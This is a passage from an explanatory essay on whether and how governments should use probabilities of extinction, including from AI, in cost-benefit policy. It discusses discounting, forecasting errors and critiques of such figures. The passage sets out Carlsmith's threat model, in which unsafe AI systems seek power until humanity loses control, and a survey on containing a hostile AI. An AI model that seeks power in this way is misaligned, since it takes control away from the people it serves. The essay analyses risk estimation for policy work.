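Extinction risk has also influenced climate policy, although climate change is unlikely to cause extinction. The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, concluded that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of the world's output every year, forever, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%. Most of the damage lay far in the future, so the result depended on the discount rate.

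Economists often set this rate with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*

The growth rate of consumption is *g*, and *η* is the curvature that Jones varied. Together they reflect that later generations will probably be richer and value an extra dollar less. The pure time discount rate, *δ*, is the rate at which well-being itself counts for less because it comes later. Stern thought it wrong to value people less for being born later, and he thought the only good reason to discount their well-being was that they might never exist. He therefore set *δ* equal to an assumed yearly probability of extinction, 0.1%.

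Over a century, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 9.5%. The Stern Review acknowledged that this seemed high, and that humanity would be remarkably lucky to have survived so long if the risk had always been so large. The yearly figure is 870 times the upper limit on natural extinction risk implied by the long survival of the human genus. Stern needed the number for his formula, but some people treated it as a forecast. In 2016 *The Atlantic* reported a calculation by the Global Challenges Foundation, based on Stern's 0.1%, that Americans were more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

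With a curvature of 1 and growth of 1.3%, Stern's discount rate was 1.4%. In his 2007 review of Stern's work, the economist Martin Weitzman preferred a *δ* of 2%, growth of 2% and a curvature of 2, which give a rate of 6%. The table shows how much it would be worth paying today to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years.

| Assumptions | Discount rate | Worth paying today |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 1.4% | $247,000 |
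| Stern's, with a tenth of the extinction risk | 1.31% | $270,000 |
| Stern's, with ten times the extinction risk | 2.3% | $100,000 |
| Stern's, with Weitzman's *δ* of 2% | 3.3% | $37,000 |
| All of Weitzman's | 6% | $2,500 |

If the true extinction risk were a tenth of what Stern assumed, the case for acting on climate change would be only 9% stronger. The case was strong because of his ethical claim that only the risk of extinction justifies discounting the well-being of future people. Weitzman's 2% was closer to the impatience people show when they save and invest, and was not a competing estimate of extinction risk.

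A higher extinction risk usually justifies more spending in Jones's spending model, because the money reduces that risk, but it justifies less spending on the climate in Stern's formula, because it is more likely that nobody will be around to benefit.

### Values against probabilities

In all three cases, a change in what people value can alter the answer as much as a large change in the probability, and often more. When Jones raised the top of his risk range from 2% to 10%, making the average risk five times higher, average spending rose from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%. When he kept the original risk range but also counted one future generation as large as the present population, spending rose to 18.4%. There is no reason in the model to count only one future generation.

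The same value assumption can also support caution in one policy area and risk-taking in another. Stern used a curvature of 1, which gave a low discount rate and a strong case for caution about the climate. In Jones's growth model, the same curvature leads people to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for higher consumption. Someone who adopted a curvature of 2 to be more careful about AI would also put less value on preventing climate damage to richer generations. An official who uses one value for AI and another for the climate should be able to explain why.

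The probability still matters a great deal when a small change in it crosses a threshold. If the yearly risk in Jones's growth model is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice is to stop using AI immediately, whether the curvature is 1, 2 or 3. The probability also matters when forecasters disagree widely. In the Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, while the median AI expert put it at 1.1%. If everything else is set to Jones's central values, the best amount to spend is nothing at 0.03% and more than 15% of GDP a year at 1.1%.

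## Where the calculation goes wrong

An official can put a reasonable probability into the expected-loss formula and still reach a bad conclusion. Some common errors change the result more than switching between AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates would, and better forecasting would not fix them.

### Confusing the risk level with the risk reduction

Forecasts usually take into account the precautions that the forecaster expects, so they can understate what a policy would achieve. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 10% if governments don't require safety tests for powerful AI and 2% if they do, and sees a 75% chance that they will. The forecast is then 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). An official who reads 4% as the risk without tests, and knows that tests remove four fifths of the risk, will calculate that a testing law removes 3.2 percentage points, when it actually removes 8.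 An official who thinks 4% is too low to justify a law makes a worse mistake, because the forecast is low mainly because the forecaster expects the law to pass.

Policies can also raise the risk. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) reports that Ord thinks researching ways to deflect asteroids would be a bad idea. Mining companies and armies would probably use the technology too, and they would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. For a policy like this, the share of risk removed is negative, so a higher estimate of the risk makes the policy look worse.

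The obvious remedy is to ask forecasters to estimate the risk with and without the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) makes such conditional forecasts for policies on nuclear risk, among others. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop where professional forecasters and subject experts did the same for AI policies, starting from four scenarios for 2030. One question was how many leading AI laboratories there would be under each policy, since more laboratories could intensify the race. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* reports that the group studying limits on computing power thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh any increase in racing.

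Conditional forecasts can still mislead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. Forecasts conditional on an AI law have the same problem, since governments are more likely to pass such laws when AI looks dangerous. In the invented example below, AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and the law halves the risk in both cases.

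| | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Chance that the law passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 10% | 5% | 80% |
| AI is easy to control | 1% | 0.5% | 20% |

The law halves the risk, but its passage would be a sign that AI is probably hard to control, so the overall risk if it passes is 4.1%. If it doesn't pass, AI is probably easy to control, and the risk is 2.8%. A perfect forecaster would give these two numbers, and an official who compared them would wrongly conclude that the law increases the risk.

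Asking about the hard and easy cases separately solves the problem here because only one hidden fact matters. With ten such facts, each true or false, there would be 1,024 combinations. Alexander points out that nobody could ask people for so many forecasts, but an AI model could produce them cheaply. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

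The Institute is now testing forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A model that predicts that difference well can distinguish causes from coincidences in a game whose rules it can learn. It is harder to test whether the model can predict the effect of an AI treaty, because nobody can replay the real world without the treaty.

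### The optimizer's curse

Governments usually compare several policies and choose the one with the best estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen policy tends to do worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

Suppose an analyst scores ten worthless policies, and the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of one unit. Some scores will be too high by luck, and the analyst will pick the highest. On average, that policy will seem to be worth 1.54 units. The figure is 0.85 with three policies and about two with thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If each policy costs one unit, a government that compares all ten has an 82% chance of finding at least one that seems worth its cost.

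Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The policy the analyst picks has an estimate at least as high as the truly best policy's, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best policy's, which is zero on average.

The curse is weaker when the policies' true values differ. If three policies have true values one unit apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally gave 0.22 for this case but corrected it in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

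Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two policies are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the analyst has a 75% chance of picking a policy whose estimate is too high, because that happens whenever at least one estimate is. If the errors always match, the chance is only 50%, and the chosen policy's estimate is right on average. Estimates for AI policies all use the same probability of catastrophe and the same loss, so a mistake in either affects every policy. The curse comes mainly from the estimates of how much of the risk each policy removes, which have the least evidence behind them.

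Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value also favours policies that analysts know little about. Suppose ten policies are all worthless, but five are well studied, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of one unit, and five are speculative, with a standard deviation of three. The best-looking well-studied policy will score 1.16 on average, and the best-looking speculative one about 3.5. A government that compares asteroid detection with untested AI treaties should expect a bias towards the treaties, whichever is really better.

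The correction is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it (the prior), and to move it further when it is less reliable:

adjusted estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior

The weight *w* is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends this adjustment for estimates of how much good charities do in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). It had asked Dario Amodei, later chief executive of Anthropic, to work out the formula.

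If safety laws typically remove 5% of a risk, give or take 5 percentage points, and an analyst estimates that a new law will remove 25%, give or take 10, then *w* is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 9%. If the analyst's margin of error were 5 points instead of 10, the adjusted estimate would be 15%. The adjustment can change which policy ranks first when the estimates have different errors, but if every policy has the same prior and the same error, it affects only whether the top policy is worth its cost.

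The hard part is choosing the prior. GiveWell describes how BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to every beer's real ones, so a beer with a single five-star review scores about 3.8. GiveWell believed that the site used to add more than ten, and that the rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. BeerAdvocate at least knows its beers' average score, but nobody knows how much of the risk an average AI law removes.

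Analysts can partly get around this by estimating the prior from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and that the statistician's own paper did too a year later. If the ten policies' scores vary no more than errors alone would explain, the analyst should conclude that the policies are about equally good and move every score close to the average. That would expose the false winner in the example of ten worthless policies, but only if the analyst knows how large the errors are.

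### Multiplying a chain of steps

Many forecasters estimate the risk from AI by listing the steps that lead to catastrophe and multiplying their probabilities. The best-known example is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He put these probabilities on six steps occurring by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had occurred:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible to build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65% |
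| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%, according to Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

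Multiplying the probabilities of the steps goes wrong if the forecaster's doubts about different steps have a common cause. Suppose there are two steps, each with a probability of 10% if AI is easy to control and 90% if it is hard, and the two cases are equally likely. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each 50%, and multiply to get 25%. But the chance of both steps happening is 1% in the easy case and 81% in the hard case, so the true answer is the average, 41%. With six such steps the true answer is about 27%, while multiplying 50% six times gives 1.6%.

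A careful forecaster can avoid the error by asking, at each step, what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. If the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the probability of the second step is 82%, not 50%, and the probability of both is 50% × 82%, or 41%. Few people do this naturally, particularly when they fill in six boxes on a form. Correlation can also work in the other direction. If whatever makes one step 90% likely makes the other 10% likely, the probability of both is 9%, not 25%.

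Bates applied Carlsmith's approach to a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey covered the risk of an AI out of human control causing catastrophe, assuming that AI matching human abilities gets built. Multiplying the average answers to the six steps gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, using a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have found no alien civilisations. Each simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5%. Bates gave the geometric mean, 1.6%, as the best estimate of the risk.

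Many simulations gave a low risk because one low answer makes the whole product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise that, even at 100%. The average risk is still about 18.7%, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the draws are independent. Bates got 1.6% by summarising the same results with a different kind of mean.

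Which summary a government should use depends on what it has to decide. Say there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The median risk is 0.1%, the geometric mean is about 0.2% and the ordinary mean is 5.1%. A policy that costs 1% of the loss from catastrophe and removes the whole risk would be worth buying if the government used the mean, but not if it used the median. If the government has to choose now, it should use the mean, as in other cost-benefit calculations. The median shows that the risk is probably low, which is useful for deciding whether to investigate further. Bates recommends investigating further, and suggests starting with whether people could contain a hostile AI, because the answers to that question did a lot to separate the dangerous simulations from the safe ones.

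The simulations behind the 18.7% draw each step's answer from a different respondent, which removes any correlation between the steps. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. Someone who expects AI to be hard to make safe may also expect it to be hard to contain, but the simulations can combine that person's pessimism on one step with another respondent's optimism on the next. When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%. Among the experts it was 39.1%, compared with 29.6% from multiplying their answers for each step. Correlation would explain why the direct answers are higher, but so would routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

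The chain also covers only one AI system, as Bates acknowledges. If each new system independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of ten systems would cause one would be about 40%.

### Ignoring the risk in later centuries

People who argue for preventing extinction often multiply a cut in today's risk by the value of everything humanity might achieve later. If humanity could survive for a billion years (10 million centuries), cutting this century's extinction risk from 20% to 18% seems to gain 2% of that time, or 200,000 centuries. This assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will survive all the others.

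The result is very different if every century is as dangerous as this one. Let each century that humanity survives be worth *v*, let the risk of extinction be *p* in every century, and suppose a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. Surviving this century gains *v*, plus a (1 − *p*) chance of another *v* in the next century, plus a (1 − *p*)² chance of another in the century after that, and so on. This sum comes to *v*/*p*. The policy raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *p*, so its value is

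*f* × *p* × *v*/*p* = *f* × *v*

If the risk is the same in every century, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. At 20% per century, halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5 centuries, a gain of half a century. At 2%, halving it adds 1 point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50 centuries, which is also a gain of half a century. The policy that seemed to gain 200,000 centuries removes a tenth of this century's risk, so it gains a tenth of a century.

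Thorstad takes this model from Ord and uses it to challenge people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In most versions of the model, reducing the risk is less valuable when the risk is higher. A policy that removes a fixed number of percentage points, rather than a fraction of the risk, is worth a hundred times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%. If the value of a century grows in proportion to how far away it is, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth as much as 50 centuries like this one at 0.2%, but only half a century at 20%. If all centuries are equally valuable, even removing a tenth of a 20% risk from every century, forever, would gain only five ninths of a century.

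The usual reply is that extinction risk is exceptionally high now but will fall if humanity survives this period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". The table, adapted from *High risk, low reward*, shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of risk afterwards.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
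|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The policy can be enormously valuable only if the danger passes quickly and the risk then becomes very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with one who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to get through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive the weekend, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

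Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither he nor Ord explained how that would cut the risk by so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, but most of the feared risks come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but a hostile AI or an engineered virus could probably reach them there. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger by managing the other risks, which is a large omission for anyone deciding about AI.

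Another reply is that nobody can be sure the risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. Even a small chance that the risk will fall makes a large difference to the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it drops to 0.01% per century after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries, nearly all of them from the case where the risk drops.

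Doubt about a constant risk has a similar effect. The same essay mentions the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the 0.1% yearly risk in the Stern Review was at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it would last 10,000. Someone who finds the two figures equally believable should expect humanity to last 5,500 years. A constant yearly risk of about 0.018% would give the same average, and that is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

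None of this weakens the case for protecting people alive now. For them, a policy that cuts risk by a given fraction is worth more when the risk is higher. In a population of 8.2 billion, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth prevents 164 million expected deaths, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth prevents 16.4 million. Thorstad's objection therefore doesn't apply to cost-benefit analyses that count only people alive now, like Charles Jones's.

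### Letting enormous stakes swamp tiny probabilities

An unlikely future can determine the result of the calculation if it is valuable enough. Philosophers illustrate the problem with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people unless you hand over some money. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name a number of victims so large that the expected loss from refusing exceeds the value of the money.

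GiveWell argues that the adjustment for unreliable estimates solves this problem. Suppose you expect from experience that the value of an action averages zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. The mugger claims that paying is worth *X* units, and the error in that claim has a standard deviation of *X* units. The adjusted value is then *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1 unit, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Once the claim exceeds 1 unit, raising it further gives you less reason to pay.

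That matches common sense, but it assumes that the value of actions follows a normal curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. But a few people have had extraordinary influence. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. A prior that allows more for such cases discounts large claims less, and under some priors it would again make sense to pay the mugger.

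In 2009 Martin Weitzman, one of the Stern Review's critics, proved a result about climate policy that raises the same difficulty. Researchers have limited data for estimating how much the planet will probably warm and how uncertain that estimate is. This produces a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem, because it implies that society should give up almost anything to reduce the danger slightly.

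In a simplified example, warming has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting consumption to a half, a 1 in 2,000 chance of cutting it to a quarter, a 1 in 4,000 chance of cutting it to an eighth, and so on without end. If halving consumption lowers well-being by 1 unit, then with a curvature of 2, cutting it to a quarter lowers well-being by 3 units and cutting it to an eighth lowers it by 7. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives 0.001, 0.0015, 0.00175 and so on. These terms never shrink, so their sum has no limit. If each outcome were a quarter as likely as the one before it, instead of half as likely, the sum would be only about 0.0027.

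The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second condition implausible, because a society with such preferences would spend almost any amount to prevent even a minute chance of extinction, and no society does. Societies may simply be careless about the risk, but if the loss has an upper limit, the expected loss is still finite.

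Weitzman accepted this, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the limit. In the example, the expected loss is 0.018 if the possibilities stop after ten halvings of consumption and 0.038 if they stop after twenty, and it's hard to say what ten or twenty halvings would mean for human life. If only living people count, the loss from extinction has a natural limit, which is $82 quadrillion at $10 million per life. That limit disappears, or at least becomes very hard to estimate, once future generations count too.

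Some philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that enormous stakes can make up for any probability, however small. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues, among other things, that if people reject it, their preference between two policies may depend on how much good they think there was in ancient Egypt, even though neither policy can change that.

Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every alternative has a serious drawback as well. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, then for a hundred years with a slightly smaller chance, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 10,000 trades the person has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will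 almost certainly die at once.

Someone who thinks the final ticket is worse than the first can respond in two ways. They can refuse one of the trades, but then they must turn down a vastly greater benefit to avoid a tiny extra risk, however large the benefit is. Or they can hold that every ticket is better than the one before and the last is still worse than the first, which makes their preferences circular. Beckstead and Thomas don't claim to know which of these positions is the least bad.

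A government might ignore every probability below some threshold, as the philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed. The result then depends on how officials divide up the risks. A regulator that ignores anything below 1 in 10 million would approve 100,000 separate experiments that each had a 1 in 20 million chance of causing a catastrophe, even though together they would have about a 0.5% chance of causing one. Adding up related risks before applying the threshold avoids this, but someone has to decide which risks are related.

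Most published estimates of AI risk are far too large for this debate to matter. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, and people insure their homes against smaller risks. The problem arises with the effect of a single grant or regulation. If a grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, it saves 0.008 expected lives among people alive today. Counting 10,000 trillion possible future people as well raises that to 10,000 expected lives. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a reduction of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, or from a slight increase. An analyst should therefore report the result for present people separately, so that officials can see when the case for a policy depends on counting possible future people.

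## Whether governments should use the figures at all

An analyst can avoid every error in the last section and still start from a worthless probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think this is normal for AI. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts. They think all three fail for extinction by AI. They object only to using such forecasts in public policy, not to making them as academic work or to help with private decisions.

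Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate for the next decade revived this argument. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the number "a hunch with a percent sign", though her article also changed his "next decade" to "by 2030". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence that nobody has, and that people can warn about AI without giving one.

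### Past cases and theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, such as drivers in the same city. A different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder in politics. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is far less like any past event than a Greek exit was. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

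Forecasters can reply that every event is unique in some way. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast over 500 political events for an American intelligence agency. Their combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. But the organisers picked questions whose answers experts considered 10% to 90% likely (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022, *False Dichotomy Alert*). The tournaments show that people can forecast one-off events, but not that they can forecast very unlikely ones with no precedent. When Freitas Groff tried to use reference classes to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, the answers ranged from 0.03% to 4%, about as wide a spread as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

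A missing reference class doesn't make a risk small, though. If astronomers confirmed that an alien spacecraft would arrive in twenty years, governments would prepare even without a similar past event to learn from.

A good theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases to go on. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Physics likewise lets scientists estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computation the human brain performs and assumed that an equally capable AI would need about as much. Even if they are right, that doesn't show whether people could control the AI. Joe Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, but he relies on judgement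 rather than theory for the probability of each step.

### What a subjective number adds

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a probability is a guess if it isn't based on past cases or a theory. They read the reasons that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave for their estimates, and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

One argument for using figures is that words are worse at conveying probabilities. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean better odds. Mellers and colleagues also cite research on how people interpret "possible", in which the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points.

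Numbers also make changes of opinion easier to see. Metaculus's combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. On 28 January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase that would have been hard to mark right or wrong afterwards. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute makes a similar case for extinction estimates. He says people who debate AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but seldom say so.

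These replies show that a number can reveal a disagreement even if it is inaccurate. They are weaker on accountability. Forecasts of the invasion could be checked within weeks, but nobody will ever score a forecast of extinction. Forecasters can be held to account only for their forecasts of earlier events, such as AI's effects on jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind. Numbers can also be misread. Narayanan and Kapoor note that experts were bewildered when Lina Khan gave 15% as an optimistic estimate.

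The more serious reply is that a government still has to judge the risk even if it declines to state an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their upper limit for a techno-optimist estimate near 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim requires comparing two risks, and a reader commenting on the essay asks how they can be confident about it if nobody can estimate either.

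Officials' unstated judgements are unlikely to be better than stated ones. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Trainers could detect and correct the overconfidence only because the officials had stated their judgements in a checkable form.

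### Telling forecasters of rare events apart

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still deserve trust because of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this argument with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it exactly, and G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. G would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

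They find that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better average score under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Under the Brier score, F would need on the order of a trillion.

The reason is that the two forecasters rarely differ, and differ only slightly when they do. G's minimum, *ε*, is 0.01 here. Only a share *ε* of events fall below it, and on those F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is about *ε*/4. F's average advantage over all events is therefore about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025. Luck affects the scores far more. The variance is about 0.1 per forecast, so the error in an average of *N* forecasts is √(0.1/*N*). For this error to be as small as F's advantage, *N* must be on the order of 1/*ε*⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, F's advantage is proportional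 to *ε*³, so *N* must be on the order of 1/*ε*⁶.

These enormous numbers depend on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever the probability is 1% or more, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 shared forecasts would then be enough under the logarithmic score, only about 1,000 of them for events below 1%.

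Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent disasters that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If the forecasts were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one disaster, so a record with none would be strong evidence against the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such overestimates undetectable. Their conclusion still holds for AI, but mostly because there aren't 300 independent disasters comparable to an AI takeover, not because of the scoring rules.

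They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, someone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to aim high. Their footnote explains more exactly that the best answer is the mean of the probabilities the forecaster finds believable. Someone who finds 1% and one in a million equally believable should report about 0.5%. But that is also the right number for calculating an expected loss, so a government that uses it for that purpose isn't making an error.

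### Reasons the public can examine

Better forecasts wouldn't answer the essay's political argument. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. In their view, a government that imposed one would owe an explanation to the people who would have benefited from those models, and a forecast of 3% isn't enough unless the forecasters can explain how they reached it. They conclude that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, so they discuss at length why estimates might be too high and leave aside why they might be too low.

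The demand for reasons is sound, but it applies to allowing superintelligent AI as well as to restricting it. A government that lets companies build it exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, and reasonable people also reject the belief that this risk is small. Forecasts can't settle which side has the burden of proof, because that depends on whether building such AI is more like publishing a book or running a chemical plant next to a town.

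A rule that makes companies report containment failures is easier to justify in public than a permanent ban, because its supporters can point to actual failures, while supporters of a ban have to persuade people about events that haven't happened.

### The dispute over extreme events

The statistician Nassim Taleb has a different objection, about the size of disasters. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) discuss pandemics and wars, where past averages are nearly useless because one event can kill more people than all the others combined. They calculate that when the top 20% of cases make up 80% of the total, an average needs 100 trillion observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution.

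A forecast that losses will exceed some threshold doesn't solve this. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the expected loss from events above a threshold *K* as

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*

where *P*(*x*) is the chance that losses exceed *x*, and the integral runs from *K* to infinity. The first term is the number that people usually calculate. The second covers losses beyond the threshold, and it can be much larger.

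Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people. Multiplying that chance by a million gives 10,000 expected deaths, but this leaves out deaths beyond the first million. If the chance of exceeding a death toll is inversely proportional to the square of that toll, the full expected number is 20,000. If the power is 1.1 instead of 2, it is 110,000. If the power is 1 or less, as Taleb and his co-authors estimate for pandemics, the formula gives infinity, although the world's population limits the actual number.

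The objection is strong against forecasts of events that kill "at least 10% of humanity", because a minimum death toll doesn't indicate how much worse the event could be. It is much weaker against forecasts of extinction, where the loss among people alive today has a fixed limit.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo conclude that more uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane while that is still possible. They limit this advice to threats that can multiply and spread through a whole system, and admit that some claims of risk are frivolous.

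Tetlock and colleagues reply that separating serious claims from frivolous ones requires a judgement of probability, even an unstated one. Without one, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. The passenger's choice is also easy because leaving a plane is only a minor inconvenience.

They expect their methods for improving forecasts to help less as events become rarer, and concede that nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping. In their illustration, to catch half of all real threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of threats, the false-alarm rates would be 90% and 96%. This suggests that a government that must catch almost every threat would gain little from the better forecasters.

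Each side chose an example that supports its view. Taleb's side asks what a commander would do differently if the chance of conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Tetlock's side asks what a president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. The examples don't conflict, because a tenfold rise is far more likely to change a decision than a two-point rise.

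### Reporting confidence separately

A government could keep the numbers but stop treating them as equally well founded. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, propose that analysts report their confidence separately from the probability, and divide it into three parts:

- how much of the estimate rests on reliable evidence and how much on prior assumptions
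- how widely reasonable opinions differ
- how much the estimate is likely to change with further study

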